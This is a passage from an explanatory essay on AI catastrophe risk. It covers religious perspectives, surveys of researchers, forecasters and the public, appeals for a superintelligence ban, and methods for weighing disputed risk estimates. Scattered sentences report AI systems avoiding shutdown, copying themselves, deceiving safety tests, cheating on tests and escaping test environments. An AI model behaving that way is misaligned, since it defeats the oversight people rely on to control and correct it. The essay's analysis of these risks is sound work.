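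The duty also has a basis that doesn't depend on the odds. In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues that if people drove themselves extinct, they would completely fail to fulfil the nature God gave them, and would be guilty of a radical form of hubris. It is wrong to risk this even if God would probably prevent it, just as it is wrong to fire a gun into a crowd that a bulletproof screen will probably protect. An earlier version, *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, limited the argument to cases where people cause their extinction directly and no other intelligence replaces them. That would include a takeover by superintelligent machines if the machines weren't intelligent in Aquinas's sense, as Thomists such as the *Public Discourse* author believe, but not if they were.

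One of the priest's readers pointed out that even complete certainty about an outcome doesn't make the work unnecessary. The reader had been certain of finishing a comment on the essay, and still had to write it. In another example, from the Acts of the Apostles, Paul is a prisoner on a ship in a storm, and an angel promises him that nobody aboard will die. When the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, Paul warns the soldiers guarding him that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose.

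## How opinion divides among researchers, forecasters and the public

Knowing someone's religion or profession isn't enough to tell how much they fear AI. A believer can trust God's promises and still take precautions, and AI researchers disagree about an intelligence explosion almost as much as theologians disagree about human extinction.

### Researchers at companies and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

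The 20 did not necessarily expect an explosion, because the interviewers defined automated research much more broadly. It covered any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, and a system that writes most of a company's code arguably qualifies already. They counted a process as an intelligence explosion only if it eventually no longer needed people. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner.

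Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with ideas that change a field. Everyone at the companies said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that these conversations were encouraged, whereas one academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

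Company researchers thought academics were sceptical because they hadn't seen firsthand how quickly the models were improving. Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and have to impress investors. Both explanations may be true, but they don't show which side is right about the obstacles.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to spend up to an hour on the subject were probably more interested in it than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. But the interviewers looked for people who disagreed, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion and the reasons behind it.

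The interviews also took place before most of the evidence of acceleration appeared. One company researcher guessed that AI needed about five more doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. By November 2026 the best public models were most of the way to 40 hours on METR's tests. A doctoral student who doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. The gap between companies and universities may therefore have narrowed since, but nobody has repeated the interviews.

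### What forecasters expect

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

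The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. In a study published in 2024, it brought together a group of people concerned about AI and a group of sceptics, 22 people in all. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected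 the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the concerned group putting the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. This question was broader, covering large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. Since an intelligence explosion would bring powerful AI sooner, it matters more to this dispute than the low figure of 0.12 per cent suggests.

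Since 2025 the institute has run a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. Superforecasters also take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording, because it had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A respondent could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

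In April and May 2026 the panel considered AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly every kind of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. These forecasts are very far from Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

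The following month, the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chances of one related to AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe this large.

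The panel has so far tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The test is small, with GPT-5.2 solving five of 15 problems, but the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. People who underestimate AI's abilities may also be giving too little weight to the rapid scenario, which carries higher risks.

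The public is less optimistic than experts about AI's overall effect but thinks a disaster is less likely. Among the public, 42 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. Yet the public gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while experts gave a 62 per cent chance. People can dislike what AI is doing to daily life without expecting a disaster, and many experts expect both great benefits and at least one disaster.

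### Whether believers are more worried

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. There is little evidence about how religion affects this concern, and hardly any of it is about an intelligence explosion.

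Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how worried they were about eight possible developments, including faked election material, robot carers and police use of predictive software. More religious people worried slightly more. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern, also on a seven-point scale, so the most religious people scored about half a point higher than the least religious. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, income, race, gender, party and experience with AI.

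The published analysis doesn't control for age, though, and older people tend to be both more religious and warier of AI. It could also understate religion's effect because it controls for trust in science, which religion may itself influence. More religious people were no more likely to oppose further AI development or to think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Only one of the eight developments, robots becoming conscious, is at all close to superintelligence, and none involves people losing control of AI or dying out.

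Politics probably doesn't explain why religious people are more concerned. Party made no significant difference to concern in this survey. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

Other research is mixed. Palm and colleagues cite a study of Polish university students in which those with strong religious beliefs were more prone to fear AI. They also cite experiments in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations.

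*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public about machines that could have experiences of their own. Religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such machines, after allowing for age, gender, politics and use of AI. More religious AI researchers, however, were more likely to want governments to encourage them. Religion may affect people differently depending on what they know about AI, or AI research may attract an unusual group of believers. These results concern machines that can feel, which is a different matter from machines that can escape control.

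Christian polling organisations have asked much more about harm to the faith. In a survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025, the research company Barna found that 83 per cent of practising Christians worried that AI might misinterpret Scripture, compared with 74 per cent of all adults. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 73 per cent also feared it could lead people to lose their faith, but 48 per cent trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. More congregants (72 per cent) than clergy (63 per cent) worried about AI replacing the clergy.

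Concern about AI also varies with belief among churchgoers. In Lifeway Research's September 2025 survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 per cent of the others, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*. These worries are closer to the theologians' warnings about idolatry than to fear of an intelligence explosion.

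### Beliefs about the end of the world

We may learn more from people's beliefs about the end of the world than from how religious they are. For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

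The researchers asked how soon the world would end, whether people or God would cause it, how much influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each respondent then considered one of five kinds of global risk, one of which was technological and included unregulated AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, writes that they also asked whether people would support extreme measures against the risk, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on it.

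People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, while those who thought God would cause the end were less willing. Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to think God would cause it, but nearly everyone, religious or not, thought humans would play a part. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

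This gives some support to Torres's worry that trust in God's control could make people neglect dangers. It also counts against the idea that people who expect the end soon will give up. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good were more willing both to tolerate the risks and to support extreme measures against them.

The study is less informative about AI, because only about a fifth of the respondents considered technological risks, and AI was one of several. A survey taken at a single time also cannot show that beliefs about the end of the world cause attitudes to risk, since someone already frightened by the news might come to expect the end sooner.

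### Agreement on what to do

People who fear AI for different reasons have signed the same appeals. More than 71,000 people have signed the best known, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

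Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists him with the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. Hinton, Bengio and evangelical leaders also signed, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

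The statement's preamble helps explain how they could all sign it. It lists possible losses of work, freedom, dignity and control, as well as human extinction, and signatories didn't have to share every concern. It also welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, much as the evangelical letter to Trump had five months earlier. Signatories could also disagree about what the statement called for. News reports called it a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

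The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also released a poll of Americans. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reports that about 64 per cent thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. A campaigning group chose the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but even a large error would leave supporters of fast, unregulated development in the minority.

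Religious leaders have joined other appeals with different aims. The day after the statement came out, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed a separate declaration that AI must remain under human control. The signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore, who helped write the letter to Trump (Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). In June 2026 the World Council of Churches joined some 200 other groups in a statement about systems armies already have, asking companies and governments to stop using AI to help select and kill military targets (Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*).

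*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, sets out 34 principles. The supporters who agreed on them include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, trade unions, the Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that they want a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute, which helped coordinate the declaration, of spreading doom and helping China win the AI race.

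People could sign any of these appeals without agreeing about God, the soul or the growth equations. Similarly, the AI researchers interviewed disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was likely and whether governments should set firm limits on AI research, but almost all favoured making the companies' work more transparent.

Such agreement may not last. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence would be safe, a signatory who feared only extinction would have little reason to oppose it. One who thought it would degrade human beings would still object, and would have to hope that the public objected too.

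## How to judge a claim of catastrophe when informed people disagree

People can sign the same appeal without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but a government choosing between a reporting rule and a halt to research needs some idea of how large the danger is. It can't wait for Christiano and Thorstad to agree, but it can separate the ways a catastrophe might happen, roughly estimate how likely each one is, and ask what evidence should change those estimates.

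People use "catastrophe" for outcomes of very different sizes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study worse outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They warn that evidence for a severe disaster isn't automatically evidence for extinction, because people live in many places and some might adapt. In the example worked out here, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the threshold the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used.

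### Catastrophe with an explosion and without one

An AI catastrophe either involves an intelligence explosion or doesn't, so the total risk is a sum:

risk = (chance of an explosion × chance of catastrophe if there is one) + (chance of no explosion × chance of catastrophe if there is none)

Proving that no explosion is coming would reduce the first bracket to zero but not the second, which covers dangers that don't depend on an explosion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe one such danger in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Researchers found that an AI system built to design medicines could easily produce thousands of potential chemical weapons instead, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system didn't improve itself and had no goals of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki add organisations that divide responsibility so finely that nobody checks the whole,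 and companies that test less because they fear their competitors will do the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh's suggestion that many smaller harms could weaken society until a single shock causes irreversible collapse.

Each of these routes needs its own evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers forecasts of gradual disempowerment rather unlikely, and criticizes one for depicting AI systems that run society unchallenged. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a reconstruction of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. That is a fair reason to assign a lower probability to slow routes to catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that a small group could release in an afternoon.

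Splitting the risk also guards against the common mistake of focusing on the most vivid scenario and neglecting the others. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalls being captivated by the idea of a sudden, all-powerful machine. Slower possibilities felt much less real, even though Wulfsohn would have put the chance of the sudden one well below 50 per cent. A critic can make the same mistake by refuting the most vivid scenario and feeling that the danger has gone.

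### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an explosion by about 2050 at 2 per cent and a believer puts it at 30 per cent. Both then read METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If an explosion were coming, the chance of such a speed-up would be high, say 90 per cent. If not, the chance might still be 30 per cent, since reasoning models brought a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. The speed-up is therefore three times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is if none is coming.

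Under Bayes's rule, each person should multiply their odds by three. The sceptic's odds go from 2:98 to 6:98, or a chance of about 6 per cent. The believer's go from 30:70 to 90:70, or about 56 per cent. Suppose they agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if there is an explosion and 1 per cent if there isn't. The 1 per cent figure is the panel's median expert estimate for 2050 if AI progresses slowly.

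| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion, before the evidence | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of an explosion, after the evidence | 6% | 56% |
| Risk of catastrophe with an explosion | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Risk of catastrophe without one | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Total risk | 1.5% | 6% |

Proof that no explosion was coming would cut the believer's estimate of the total risk from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. The sceptic's would fall only from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent, because most of the risk in that estimate does not depend on an explosion.

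The two estimates are also further apart in percentage points than when they started, although both people reasoned correctly from the same evidence. More evidence would eventually bring the estimates together, but they mustn't count it twice. METR's index and its time horizons both favour tasks with checkable answers, so someone who tripled the odds for each would be counting much of the same information twice.

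Reassuring evidence needs the same care. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil risk engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would make an evident failure hidden. After such training, a safe model and a dangerous one would both pass, so a pass should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

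### What other industries must achieve

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people. Staff at the American nuclear regulator proposed a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core (NRC 1997). For airliners, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* requires the chance of a catastrophic system failure to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may be enough to cause one.

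If the risk is spread evenly over 25 years, the sceptic's 0.6 per cent is about 1 in 4,300 a year, and the believer's 5.6 per cent is about 1 in 440. Even the sceptic's figure slightly exceeds HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and the catastrophe in the example would kill at least 800 million.

HSE's limit on individual risk gives a different answer. HSE says nobody should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from a risk imposed on the public. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, each person's chance of death would be about 1 in 43,000 on the sceptic's figure, which is within the limit, and 1 in 4,400 on the believer's, which is above it. HSE adds that concern about the effect on society often matters far more than the individual limits.

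The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. Before the first test, some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Arthur Compton recalled a limit on acceptable risk of about three in a million, though historical accounts differ. If only a tenth of the sceptic's intelligence-explosion catastrophes killed everyone, the risk would still be nearly 200 times Compton's limit.

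These comparisons have weaknesses. Engineers work from decades of accident records, while the figures for AI are guesses. HSE describes its limits as guidelines, and says the one for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations. The engineer who wrote the MIRI essay favours a halt, but admits that the essay's comparison covers a whole field instead of one project and leaves out the benefits of AI. Still, even a 0.6 per cent risk would cause alarm at a chemical plant.

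The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss doing the same for AI, for instance by capping how much a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. With an agreed limit, sceptics and believers would at least know what level of risk to compare their estimates with.

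The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.02 per cent instead of 2 per cent would end up with a yearly risk of about 1 in 400,000, which few regulators would treat as an emergency. People often give two arguments for starting that low.

### Two hundred failed doomsdays

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Every date that has passed was wrong. This is strong evidence that nobody can work out the date from scripture or visions. It is weaker evidence against predictions made by other methods, just as failed horoscopes don't discredit weather forecasts.

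Some failed secular predictions are more relevant. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was extrapolating a growth curve, but famines on that scale never came, partly because farmers began to grow much more food. People who extrapolate AI's progress should remember this, especially when they name a year.

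The record is much weaker evidence about whether extinction can happen. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets, each facing a danger with an even chance of killing everyone, and suppose somebody on each planet predicts extinction. Everyone would die on about 500 of them. Historians on the rest would truthfully report that every prediction of extinction had failed, and nobody would be left on the empty planets to record that the prediction there was correct.

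People can still learn something from having survived. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whose firing squad of expert marksmen all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, if each of the 200 predictions had concerned a real danger with an even chance of killing everyone, human survival would be astonishing, so most of those dangers were probably imaginary. But this conclusion applies only to those dangers, and hardly any of them involved superhuman machines.

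Smaller disasters leave survivors who can check whether the warnings were right, and sometimes they were. In 2002 the New Orleans newspaper *The Times-Picayune* described how a hurricane could flood the city, and Hurricane Katrina did so three years later. It is therefore fairer to judge people who fear AI by how well they predict its smaller failures. Some correctly predicted that AI agents would cheat on tests and break out of their test environments.

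To judge a claim of extinction, people have to examine how it would happen. The physicists couldn't test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived a bad result. But they understood the physics well enough to calculate that ignition was very unlikely. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superhuman AI would behave.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

Thorstad is right, as a rule of probability, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Raising a claim from a prior (starting) probability of 2 per cent to 50 per cent takes evidence that is 49 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If the prior is 0.02 per cent, the evidence has to be about 5,000 times more likely.

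Evidence this strong can look ordinary. Before a lottery draw, a particular number may have a one in ten million chance of winning. Yet a reader who sees that number reported as the winner in the next day's newspaper is right to believe it, because a newspaper would very rarely print exactly that number by mistake. Moderate evidence also adds up quickly when the pieces are independent. If each piece is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, four pieces would raise a probability of 2 per cent to above 50 per cent, and eight would do the same from 0.02 per cent.

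Choosing the prior is harder. A common method is to find similar cases and see how often they ended badly, but people can choose different cases. The prior for extinction is tiny if they group AI with other inventions, since none has wiped out humanity, but much higher if they group it with the arrival of a more capable species, since people have driven many large animals extinct. Freitas-Groff (2023) considers many such reference classes for AI catastrophe and finds that some give a yearly risk while others give the risk of a single event, such as an invention. The difference matters because a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 2.5 per cent over 25 years.

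The evidence doesn't show which reference class is correct, so a careful person will try several and be wary of any conclusion that depends on only one. The wording of the claim also affects the prior, since a tenfold speed-up in AI research is much less extraordinary than growth that continues until machines exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, accepts that diminishing returns might stop an intelligence explosion but concludes that an explosion "cannot be prudently ruled out". Nobody can rule out an alien invasion next week either, so the paper also needs to show that the probability of an explosion is high enough to matter.

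### Pascal's mugging

Some people argue that the size of the loss makes the probability almost irrelevant. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to outweigh every other concern.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces the standard objection to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Russell (2022) retells the story with an offer that reaches 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is even a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, he can expect to gain 100 happy days, which are worth more than a wallet. Pascal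 always maximises expected value, so he hands the wallet over.

Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say exactly what it is. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises him to allow for errors in his estimates of what his choices are worth. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the problem harder by removing the magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and relies on the fact that any everyday act has some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

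The Pascal's mugging objection works against anyone who accepts that the risk from AI is one in a billion and then multiplies it by trillions of future people, but not against the sceptic in the example, whose 0.6 per cent is about 1 in 170. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that. The calculation doesn't depend on future people either, since a 0.6 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of more than four million people who are alive now. Anyone who suspects a Pascal's mugging can check whether the case for acting still holds when future generations are left out.

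The problem may return for individuals, because one person's donation is very unlikely to decide whether humanity survives, even if the danger is large. A reply on the EA Forum compares supporting such causes to voting, since a single vote hardly ever decides the result, but people don't usually think anyone has tricked them into casting it. Governments need this reply less, because a law covering every leading laboratory could noticeably change the risk.

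### Why waiting is also a choice

Other people think they should suspend judgment because experts disagree. Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. David Christensen, who devised the example, thinks each friend should become less confident. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, think the friend who reasoned correctly may have good reason to remain confident.

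Christensen holds that the sceptic and the believer should move towards each other. The midpoint between 6 and 56 per cent is 31 per cent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 22 per cent. Kelly holds that whichever of them assessed the evidence better can keep their estimate. Neither view leads to a chance of zero, though some people treat the chance as zero when they say the experts disagree.

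Some experts may be better placed to judge than others. Company researchers see evidence that outsiders don't, but they also have money at stake. Arguments that dismiss a view because of its holders' motives apply to both sides. These are reasons to look at the details of each case instead of counting how many experts hold each view.

Suspending judgment also doesn't settle what to do. If two experienced foragers disagree about whether a mushroom is deadly, a dinner guest with no opinion still has to decide whether to eat it. The guest loses almost nothing by leaving it on the plate. With AI, both going ahead and holding back have serious downsides. While governments wait, companies keep building, so waiting has the same effect as permission. If a ban were already in force, waiting would prolong it and delay whatever good AI might do.

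Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive before the harm does and while people can still act on it. Measurements over the next few years could show whether AI's contribution to research is compounding, but the people who most fear an explosion expect it in those same years.

A government can partly escape this problem by deciding in advance when to act. It could require outside approval for new models once the speed-up at any company passed a stated level. Sceptics would give up little, because they don't expect any company to reach that level, and believers would get protection in the case that worries them. Such a rule works only if companies can't hide or delay the measurements that trigger it.

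### What precaution costs

HSE records the complaint that basing decisions on the worst case systematically overestimates risks, alarms the public and achieves safety at disproportionate cost. Thorstad has the more specific concern that the singularity hypothesis helped to shift charitable giving from global health and development to preventing catastrophes such as one caused by AI.

Evaluators estimate that some of the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives. To save as many in expectation, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points. That is about 4 per cent of the sceptic's explosion risk, but less than half of one per cent of the believer's. Either might think that reduction achievable, but it would be hard to check afterwards whether the money had produced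 it. Thorstad also warns that safety work can become useless when the technology changes; for example, methods designed for older, rule-based programs might be useless for today's neural networks.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Swoboda and colleagues, replying to part of this argument, find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid development that followed caused the worry. Attention to future risks can also help with present ones, because incident reports and outside tests reveal both. Thorstad's concern about charity is harder to answer, because a donor can't give the same money to two causes.

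Some precautions have much greater downsides than others. Better computer security is worth having whether or not an explosion is coming, because it also protects people from ordinary criminals. But suppose a long halt delayed new medicines, and 10 million people died as a result. The sceptic's estimate of the explosion risk implies fewer than five million expected deaths, so the halt would kill more people than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely. The believer's estimate implies 45 million, so the halt might be worth it. The two can therefore agree now on precautions with small downsides, but they will have to settle more of their disagreement before they can agree on a long halt.

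These calculations can change with new evidence. If researchers showed that self-improvement soon reaches a limit, or found a reliable way to control superhuman systems, someone whose caution depended on the odds should become less cautious. So should a Muslim who weighs the legal maxim about preventing harm against the one about rare events.

Other reasons for restraint don't depend on the odds in this way. HSE notes that some people think certain hazards are morally unacceptable and that nobody should entertain them at all. Someone who objects to superhuman AI as an idol wouldn't be swayed by engineers' proof that it was safe, but might be if a theologian persuaded them that using it needn't mean worshipping it. Riedener's argument against hubris applies even if the risk of extinction is small, but not if there is none. Secular people can have similar reasons. Someone who thinks no company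 may gamble with other people's lives without their consent won't be satisfied by a lower probability of disaster, but might accept the gamble if the public had a real chance to refuse it and didn't.
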